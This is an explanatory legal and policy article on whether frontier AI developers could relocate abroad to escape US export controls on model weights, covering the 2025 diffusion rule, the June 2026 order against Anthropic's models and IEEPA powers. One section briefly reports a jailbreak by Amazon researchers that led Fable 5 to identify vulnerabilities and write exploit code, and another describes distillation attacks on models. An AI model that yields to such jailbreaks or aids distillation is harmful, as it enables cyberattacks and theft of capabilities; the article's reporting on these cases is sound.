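# Relocation of AI Developers to Escape National Controls on Model Weights

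## What controls on model weights cover and what a developer could move

Relocation, in debates about AI regulation, means moving part of an AI developer's business abroad so that a state's rules no longer apply to it. The rules discussed here restrict the export or publication of model weights, the learned numbers that, together with a model's architecture, make up a working AI model. They matter most to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. No frontier developer is known to have left a country to escape such a control, and so far there has been little to escape. The United States wrote a worldwide licence requirement for weights in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it in November 2026. The rule is still worth close study because its drafters had to decide how to treat developers that train their models abroad.

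### Weights, copies and exports

A model's architecture is the arrangement of its mathematical operations, and it can be written in ordinary computer code. Before training, the model's outputs are close to meaningless. Training feeds the model large quantities of data and adjusts its weights step by step until the outputs improve. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the US Commerce Department's export controls on civilian technology with military uses, explained its interest in weights in the preamble to its 2025 rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Architectures and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, but the weights of an advanced model are not, and producing them takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards more easily than a customer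 can.

Despite that expense, the finished product is a file that ordinary computers can store, copy and send. If one copy reached the wrong hands, it would be hard to prevent more copies from spreading.

Sending that file abroad can be an export under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules in this field. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export to include any transmission of an item out of the country "in any manner". Uploading the file to a server in Dublin qualifies, and so does carrying it there on a hard drive. The definition doesn't require a sale, so a company can export to itself. Sending the file from Dublin to a third country is a reexport.

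An export can also occur without the file leaving the country. If a company in San Francisco reveals controlled technology to a foreign national in its own office, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently took citizenship or permanent residency. Deemed exports can involve technology or source code, but not object code (software in machine-readable form). The 2025 rule classified model weights as technology.

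Most frontier developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. The customer sends a request through an app or a programming interface and receives only the answer. Models sold this way are called closed-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download, which permanently gives up control over them. Under US law's published exclusion, the EAR does not cover technology and software that someone has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting on a public website is enough. Where the exclusion applies, a developer may need a licence to send its weights to one customer in São Paulo but not to release them to everyone.

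### Four kinds of control

A licence requirement for closed weights, like the one in the 2025 rule, restricts private copies but not publication. China has also proposed controls on weights.

A ban on publishing weights would also resolve the São Paulo oddity. The United States has no general ban of this kind, but the EAR already make exceptions to the rule that published material is not controlled. Some encryption software remains under the regulations after publication, as do files that are ready to load into a machine tool to make a firearm, even if they have been posted on the internet. BIS could add weights to these exceptions in a sentence or two, though the courts might not uphold the change.

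A requirement for approval before release applies to the product rather than the weights file. A regulator would examine a model before the developer could offer it to anyone, including customers who only see its answers. A company would have to apply even if it never exported or published the weights.

Governments can also limit access by nationality. The deemed-export rule does this for staff, and a state could do the same for users. A related test is where a customer company has its headquarters. A restriction can also apply to a single company's models. The June 2026 export order, described in the next section, concerned only Anthropic's.

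### Grounds of jurisdiction, and what can move

Whether moving abroad helps a developer escape a control depends on the ground of jurisdiction, the fact that lets a state apply its rule. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) use several grounds. They cover every item inside the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is. They also cover foreign-made technology that incorporates controlled US technology if the US share exceeds 25 per cent of the value for most destinations, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed ones.

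The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods or technology made abroad with specified US technology, even if the finished item contains nothing American. A chip made in an Asian factory can be subject to US law because of the software used to design it or the machines used to make it.

Two other grounds for jurisdiction concern people and company ownership. BIS regulates certain activities of US persons anywhere in the world, but only those involving nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and some work for foreign military intelligence. An American engineer who trains an ordinary commercial model in London does not come under the EAR merely for being a US person. Ownership matters more, since many licence conditions depend on where a firm or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Finally, a state can regulate whatever a company sells in its market, a ground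 that product regulation depends on but export law makes little use of.

To avoid being covered on these grounds, a developer could move its incorporation, its staff, its training runs, or the place from which it publishes. A new parent company in London changes the developer's ownership, but weights stored in a data centre in Virginia are still an item in the United States. Staff who move take know-how with them, and releasing controlled know-how abroad may itself need a licence. Moving the training runs helps most, because the weights are then created outside the country and are not obviously of US origin. Publishing from abroad helps only against a publication ban that depends on where the publisher is. None of these moves helps with a rule about sales unless the company also gives up its customers.

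The main difficulty with relocating is that once a control covers a model's weights, taking them abroad is itself the restricted act. A developer therefore has to leave before the control takes effect, leave before it trains the weights, or leave the weights behind and train new ones. Relocating to escape labour law is easier in this respect, because an employer does not break that law by leaving.

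### The January 2025 rule

The rule added an entry to the US control list, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, which covered the parameters of any model trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. BIS chose the amount of computing as a reasonable stand-in for capability but acknowledged that better measures might emerge. The total included later fine-tuning but not collecting and preparing the data.

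The threshold could rise automatically as open-weight models improved. ECCN 4E091 excluded any model trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the best open-weight model then available, on the reasoning that nobody would steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. Open weights were exempt whatever their size. BIS knew of no open model above 10^26 operations at the time and judged that, "for now", the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. A company could also train published weights further and keep the result closed without coming under the control, provided the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the moving threshold, whichever was higher.

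For everything else, the rule required a licence for every destination. BIS would presume denial, except for destinations on a list of eighteen allies and partners, where it would presume approval. The list included the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The rule placed no new restriction on selling access to a model through a programming interface.

Many transfers to allies needed no licence. Under eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, a company could send weights to a recipient if the headquarters of the recipient or its ultimate parent was in a listed country (the United States included). The recipient had to be located outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. It also had to store the weights in a facility that met security standards. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export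 Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) summarises these as baseline protection for chips and data, cybersecurity measures specific to AI, and rules on personnel. Deemed exports to employees of companies from the listed countries also needed no licence, so a US laboratory could have gone on employing foreign researchers.

BIS then wrote a foreign direct product rule to cover weights trained abroad. The rule applied to any 4E091 model from a plant outside the United States if a "major component" of that plant was an already controlled advanced chip or server. It applied regardless of who owned the data centre or did the training. BIS reasoned that nobody could train above 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and that many of the foreign developers trying to do so used chips made with US technology.

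### One developer, two dates

Suppose a US company wants to move to London while the 2025 rule is in force. Its next model will take 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and no open model comes near that, so the moving threshold does not exempt it.

If the company leaves before training, it forms a British parent, moves its researchers and buys chips for a British data centre. It can get the chips under the allied-country exception, with a certificate that it will not pass them to firms from outside the list. ECCN 4E091 does not stop it from taking its training code, because that entry covers parameters and none exist yet. When the company then trains its model, the weights are subject to the EAR from the start because of the chips, even though the weights have never been in the United States.

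However, weights can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. While the company keeps the weights in its own London facility, it has exported nothing. Sending a copy to its own data centre in Paris is a reexport, which the exception covers if the data centre is secure enough. Sending a copy to a Brazilian bank to run on the bank's own machines needs a licence, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial. The bank can still buy access to the model over the internet. The company is therefore in much the same position in London as it would have been in California.

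If the company waits until after training to move, the weights are in the United States and of US origin, so sending them to London is an export. The exception again allows this without a licence, provided that the recipient's ultimate parent is in a listed country and the London facility meets the storage standards. But the weights remain of US origin wherever they are, so the Brazilian bank still cannot have a copy.

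Encryption changes little here. Under the EAR, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad with strong end-to-end encryption is not an export, so long as nobody deliberately stores it in an arms-embargoed country. But using the key to release the contents to someone needs the same authorisation as an export to that person. The company could therefore store an encrypted copy of the weights in London, but that would not give it a working model there.

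The two dates differ in how firmly the US claim holds. For weights trained in London, the claim depends entirely on the foreign direct product rule. Without that rule, or with chips that no US control covered, the weights would be outside the EAR. For weights trained in the United States, the claim rests on origin, and the company could end it only by publishing the weights. A company could also split a training run between the two countries. A run of 3 × 10^26 operations crosses the 10^26 threshold a third of the way through, so on the wording of ECCN 4E091 the company could start in the United States, send the partly trained model abroad at 0.9 × 10^26 operations without a licence under that entry, and finish training in London. The finished weights would then fall under the foreign direct product rule.

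Incorporation would have mattered for a move to Singapore, which, unlike London, was not on the list. A company with its ultimate parent in the United States could still have kept weights in a secure Singapore facility under the exception. If it had moved its headquarters and ultimate parent to Singapore, it would have lost the exception and faced a presumption of denial.

BIS has pursued companies abroad on such grounds over physical goods. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes two penalties from the first half of 2026. Robert Bosch, the German engineering group, faced a civil penalty of about $36 million because two of its German subsidiaries had made sensors and software for the Chinese company Huawei in plants that used equipment derived from US technology. The legal structure is close to that of the weights rule, with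 chipmaking tools and microcontrollers in place of AI chips. Applied Materials, a US maker of chip machinery, and its Korean affiliate agreed to pay about $252 million. They had shifted assembly and testing to South Korea to keep the business of a customer that BIS had put on a restricted list, and had treated the products as foreign-made, but BIS treated them as American. This case is closer to relocation because the companies moved the last stages of the work abroad. Neither case shows what BIS could collect from a developer that had cut all its ties with the United States.

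### The law in December 2026

Accounts of what happened to the rule differ because its legal status changed late. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received instructions not to enforce it and that a formal notice would follow. No notice appeared for eighteen months. In mid-2026, Miller & Chevalier still described an informal rescission and a policy of non-enforcement, and BIS's own text of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) still contained the foreign direct product rule for weights on 17 August 2026.

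That description is now out of date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, formally rescinds the regulations behind the 2025 rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that ECCN 4E091 has been removed. The foreign direct product rule for weights applied only to items in that entry, so it no longer covers anything.

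None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists replaces ECCN 4E091 with a new control on models. The new restrictions concern computing power, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also describes the rule as covering chips and servers ("super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI). The hypothetical company could therefore send its weights to London today without the licence or exception that ECCN 4E091 once required. Closed weights of US origin are still subject to the EAR, in the residual class for unlisted items, so BIS would not have to establish jurisdiction again to restore a licence requirement. The rules on embargoed countries and prohibited users also still apply.

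Hardware is the stronger constraint for now. BIS kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, and the November rule adds a licence requirement for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting. A US laboratory that built a data centre in Singapore would be exempt, but it would need a licence for the chips if it had first moved its headquarters and parent company there.

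Congress may add controls of a different type. "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three proposals, none of them law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintentional harm their models cause to third parties.

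Of the three bills, the MONITOR Act seems to apply most directly to a foreign developer with American customers, because it covers releases in the United States wherever the model was trained. The power to block a model could work in the same way under any of the bills. Placing evaluators in a London office would be harder, although the US government could make admitting them a condition of selling in the United States. Unless Congress excluded foreign companies from its definition of covered developers, a developer that moved to London would still have these duties while it sold in the United States.

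## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off access to an AI model for the first time. For eighteen days Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, and it responded by switching them off for nearly everyone. The government imposed the control in a private letter to Anthropic alone, and it covered use of the models as well as copies of them. Because the control applied by nationality as well as location, having an office abroad would not have exempted Anthropic.

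### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters meant to block dangerous requests, especially for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

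A week earlier the White House had issued an executive order on testing advanced models before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order explicitly avoided a licensing regime, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the jailbreak and disagreed with Anthropic about how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An unnamed official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's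 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's "recklessness".

Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. All the other models it tested, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes an open letter in which nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter supports Anthropic on the narrow technical point, though the government has not published its own assessment.

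Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to obtain an individually validated licence, which the department grants case by case, before exporting or reexporting either model or transferring it within a foreign country. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement also covered deemed exports, which are releases to foreign nationals inside the United States, and Anthropic's foreign employees lost access even if they worked there.

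Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, though the company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis of the order. The statement adds that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

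### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions. According to Anthropic, the listed organisations were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 again at a listed American utility but not at a French one.

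On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often than before.

Anthropic gave four undertakings when it announced the withdrawal:

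- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards before broad release.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

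Anthropic did not describe these as conditions, and some of them extended work it was already doing. But when Lutnick explained the exemption of 26 June, he had mentioned a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Cooperation therefore seems to have been one of the conditions for the exemption, even if nobody wrote it down as one.

### The powers Lutnick used

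The order was an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for a stated item or transaction. The requirement binds the company immediately, and BIS does not have to publish the letter or ask for comments first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters also do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported from the hearing that the Anthropic letter had gone through no interagency review.

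BIS had used this tool fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but an order covering every foreign national in the world was new. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the earlier letters as often preceding broader public rules.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds that Lutnick gave. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the 2018 statute behind the EAR, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users in certain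 countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models might be diverted to such users, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story.

Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the order also barred Canadians and Japanese. The government could rightly argue that a ban limited to a few nationalities would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can borrow a Canadian's account. But the officer could borrow an American's just as easily. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of diversion some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement because of it.

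Section 4817 fits a worldwide control better because it concerns a technology rather than a list of countries, but the order may not have met its procedural requirements. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether Lutnick had followed the interagency and public notice process that, on their reading, the section requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler's testimony suggests that he did not follow it.

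### Whether using a model is an export

Even if the government had valid power to control the models, it had to show that Anthropic was exporting something. The weights of Fable 5 stayed on the servers that ran it, and a user in Toronto who sent a question received only an answer.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes controls on the model's weights, on its answers, and on access to the running model. Weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself, but controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees who handle them and hardly affect customers, who never receive them. Some answers, such as instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, might also count as technology, because the EAR define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items.

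Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that second theory hard to reconcile with the order, because Lutnick restricted the models themselves without saying which controlled items their answers would help anyone make. Most answers from a general-purpose model have nothing to do with controlled items. A ban on all access is therefore justified only if access is itself an export or if Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest.

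For foreign nationals inside the United States, using a model involves a deemed export only if it releases technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release must reveal the underlying technology, and that potential access is not enough. A person who asks Fable 5 to correct a spreadsheet learns nothing about its weights or architecture. The order also covered "sending or taking" the model out of the country, but answering a question from a user in Toronto does not send the model there.

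BIS's earlier guidance on cloud services supports the same conclusion. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of software was not an export as long as the provider did not transfer the software's technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and they were still on BIS's website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June 2026. In January, the House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes write a bill to clarify a power that an agency may already have.

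The government's best argument probably rests on distillation, in which a rival developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The rival never sees the weights but ends up with some of the abilities they produce. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek and others of doing this to its models. If enough answers can transfer what makes the technology valuable, the government could argue that giving access to a model amounts to releasing the technology.

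Harvard Law Review's reply compares the models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, yet the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports. If sharing object code is not a release despite that risk, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make it a release to give someone access to a model they never receive. The comparison works best for foreign nationals in the United States, because sending object code abroad can still be an ordinary export.

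Distillation takes many queries, so it could justify limits on bulk use or on accounts that seem to be collecting data for a rival. It is a much weaker reason to require a licence for a Canadian lawyer asking one question. On balance, the argument that access is not a release looks stronger under the rules as they stood in June. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to computing power does not settle whether access to a model is a release.

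Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the published exclusion. That seems less promising because Anthropic had offered the public a service, and nobody outside the company could download the model and pass it on.

A lawsuit by Legion LegalTech might have settled some of this. The US company, which has employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking the judge to set the order aside. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed that the government had exceeded its powers, including those under ECRA. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from controls under IEEPA, the statute on economic emergencies.

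Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. One of Legion's lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the suit had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court did not rule on the merits, so the government could try the same theory again.

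### What moving would have changed

Suppose Anthropic had already had a large data centre and research team in London on 12 June. Sending the weights there would have been an export that needed a licence. Even if a copy had already been there, Lutnick's order also covered transfers within a foreign country, so Anthropic would have needed a licence before its British engineers or a customer in Leeds could use the model.

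A British parent company might have made matters worse. Harvard Law Review notes that the EAR's definition of a foreign person includes companies not incorporated in the United States. The parent would therefore have been a foreign person, and its Californian subsidiary would have needed a licence to send it the model. The parent might also have waited longer for relief, because the exemption of 26 June went to American organisations.

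Training the model abroad is the only move that might have helped, because section 744.22 applies only to items subject to the EAR. A model trained in California is subject to the EAR wherever it goes, but a model trained in Britain by a British company is subject to the EAR only if it has some other link to US technology. In June 2026, the unenforced foreign direct product rule for weights could still have brought a large enough model under the EAR. It no longer can, because BIS removed ECCN 4E091 in November.

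A developer that trained and ran its models in Britain today could therefore make a fairly strong case that an is-informed letter of this kind did not apply to those models. It would lose that argument if controlled US technology made up more than a quarter of the value of its weights. BIS could also write a new rule or restrict the developer's supply of chips. It might use its rules on US persons, which cover some work for foreign military intelligence, but it would then have to link the developer's American staff to such work.

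The order also took effect too quickly for a developer to relocate in response. Most companies had about four months to comply with the 2025 rule after its publication, but Anthropic had only hours to comply with the order. A developer that wants to escape an is-informed letter therefore has to move before it knows whether it will receive one. It would pay the full cost of moving to avoid a restriction that lasted less than three weeks in the only case so far.

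### Allied governments and the threat of another order

Britain's favoured status under the 2025 rule did not preserve its access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. The British government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to restore that access. Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, cites a source in the Telegraph who said there was "zero chance" of special treatment. Officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than for particular allies, which is roughly what happened with Fable 5.

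The European Union also asked for an exemption. Its officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme with American officials, but TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* reported no commitment from Washington.

European politicians concluded that they depended too much on American companies. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned of "a nation that can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had lost a model they were testing. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, disagrees with those who saw a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe, and thinks the order may have reflected a real security concern or a disproportionate response. The facts fit his reading fairly well, since Americans lost access too. But European users lose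 the model whatever the motive, and a government that wants to prevent this needs developers that the US government can't control, whether they start in Europe or move there.

The threat of controls remained after the withdrawal. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the US approach to controlling these models volatile. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) accordingly puts "voluntary" in quotation marks. OpenAI had already limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

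Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was more direct in October. He is also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responsible for relations with the laboratories. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports on Michael's interview with the technology publication The Information. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, Michael said they were and mentioned past limits on exporting encryption. He said that Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model.

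Michael was describing export controls as a way to influence how a company behaves at home, whereas their usual purpose is to keep a technology from an adversary. If officials think this way, a laboratory that expects to quarrel with the government has more reason to leave. It also has more reason to be careful about how it leaves, because officials could take preparations to move as a refusal to cooperate and send a letter before the weights were out of the country.

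### Calls for developers to leave

In The Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech*, the libertarian writer Thomas Knapp urged Anthropic and its competitors to "re-domicile" and move their operations out of the United States. He wrote that they should look for a government that would promise not to interfere in return for infrastructure investment and a reasonable tax rate.

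Knapp argues that code is speech, that AI models are code, and that the government therefore may not control them. The first step rests on Bernstein v. Department of Justice, a case about encryption software. The second is doubtful, because weights are numbers produced by training rather than instructions a programmer wrote. Even if both steps are right, the conclusion goes too far, since American courts allow some regulation of protected speech. Knapp also names no country for developers to move to, and he does not discuss how a company would get a model out of the United States when the model already needs an export licence.

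In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. The statement did not mention relocating. On 30 June, the company called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers.

William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls at the Commerce Department, expects customers to move rather than developers. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Washington think tank CSIS, he argues that overly strict controls lead foreign buyers to switch suppliers and encourage other countries to develop substitutes, which buyers prefer to nothing even if they are worse at first. He says this has happened with night-vision equipment, commercial satellites, encryption and other technologies, but he gives no figures. If he is right, frontier development could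 shift abroad as foreign competitors grow, even if no American laboratory relocates.

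## The legal powers that could stop a laboratory from leaving

The June order restricted two models, and keeping a whole company in the country would take more than that. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the president already has the powers to keep one from leaving and probably would use them.

The essay concerns a company that moves in order to end the US government's leverage over it. Such a company could not keep renting American data centres from abroad, because the government could cut them off. It would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its weights. The argument has four premises:

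- Export rules let the president stop the chips from leaving.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets him freeze the company's money and block transfers of its intellectual property.
- The company could not leave secretly, and it would lose its lead if it left its assets behind.
- Officials, Congress and the public would want him to act.

The essay's two legal premises are mostly right, but the government would have to issue new orders before it could stop a laboratory from leaving. Few of the necessary restrictions were in force in December 2026, so a company that moved early or in small steps would have more freedom to relocate than the essay suggests.

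### Chips and weights

A laboratory that moved its own advanced chips abroad would be exporting them. Redwood Research points out that the president can change which exports need a licence without Congress's approval, and cites the restrictions on supplying Huawei as a precedent. The letter to Anthropic is a closer precedent, since it bound an American company and took effect the same evening.

A laboratory could probably send chips to Britain without a licence unless the government issued a new order. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule requires licences for Singapore, four other named countries and three groups of countries, and Britain is not among them. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are in one of the groups, so a laboratory that preferred the Gulf would already need a licence.

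A laboratory can also send closed weights to Britain without a licence now that BIS has removed its control on them. Redwood Research writes that moving the intellectual property would be illegal, but it would be illegal only if BIS first sent a letter or wrote a rule, or the president used IEEPA.

Wilfully violating a licence requirement under the Export Control Reform Act carries up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a company that shipped $1 billion of chips without a licence could owe $2 billion. BIS can also deny a violator export privileges, which bars others from supplying the violator with items under US control. Redwood Research adds that the government could threaten chip manufacturers' own access to American equipment and software if they kept selling to the company.

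### Emergency powers over money and property

IEEPA covers the assets that export controls miss. Under the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the president can use it only after identifying an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the United States and declaring a national emergency. The statute, as published by OFAC, the Treasury office that runs US sanctions, requires a new declaration for each new threat, so he cannot reuse an old emergency for a new purpose.

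The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, the part of IEEPA that lists what the president may then do, lets him prohibit foreign exchange transactions and bank payments involving a foreign interest. He may also block the use, transfer or export of any property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". A laboratory would almost certainly create such an interest by moving. Paying a deposit to a British landlord, assigning its weights to a London subsidiary or selling shares to a Canadian pension fund would each involve a foreign party.

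The president can freeze property during an investigation and demand records under oath. A bank that refuses a payment in good faith to comply with an order is protected from lawsuits. If the company went to court, the government could show the judge classified evidence without showing it to the company.

The condition about the source of the threat is harder to meet. If a laboratory leaves because of a quarrel with Washington, the cause is domestic. The president would probably describe the threat as foreign control of frontier AI, and Redwood Research expects the statute to cover this. That seems likely, since judges have rarely questioned a president's finding of an emergency. The president must consult Congress where possible and report to it immediately and then every six months, but he does not need its approval.

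Civil penalties under IEEPA can reach the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. Criminal penalties can reach twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine. The law also prohibits conspiring in a violation or causing one, so lawyers and bankers who arranged a forbidden move would be at risk.

However, IEEPA does not let the president take over the company. It lets him confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners he holds responsible. Redwood Research therefore expects the government to stop laboratories from leaving well before it nationalises any.

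### The Berman Amendment

One exemption in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) may cover model weights. The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and widened in 1994, bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit the import or export, commercial or not, of "information or informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include films, photographs, compact disks, artworks and news feeds.

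A file of weights is information in the ordinary sense, and the 1994 wording on formats fits a file sent over the internet. But Congress's examples are things that people read, watch or listen to, while a company uses weights to run a product. Harvard Law Review also describes the exemption in US sanctions rules as one for material that already exists. On that reading, the exemption might protect a finished model but not an agreement to train one.

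No court has decided whether model weights qualify for IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. Legion LegalTech argued that they do in its challenge to the June order, but dropped the suit before a ruling. In 2020, two federal judges relied on the exemption when they blocked restrictions that the first Trump administration had imposed on TikTok under IEEPA. Those rulings would help a laboratory only a little, because TikTok's videos are much closer than weights to the examples Congress listed in the statute.

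Even if the Berman Amendment clearly exempted model weights from IEEPA, that would not be enough to let a developer export them. The Export Control Reform Act has no equivalent exemption, so BIS could require a licence for the weights while the president used IEEPA to restrict the developer's funds. The exemption also does not cover chips, bank accounts or leases. A developer that had already published its weights would be in a better position, because the EAR also generally exclude published material.

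### The Supreme Court's tariff ruling

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. Redwood Research considers the ruling largely irrelevant to relocation because tariffs are taxes, whereas an order barring a laboratory from leaving would be an outright restriction.

The Court's opinion supports that distinction. The majority held that tariffs differ in kind from the powers Congress listed in IEEPA, a list that does not mention taxes or duties. It gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of powers the statute does grant, and said presidents may use these powers to control "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An American laboratory moving its assets to London fits that description.

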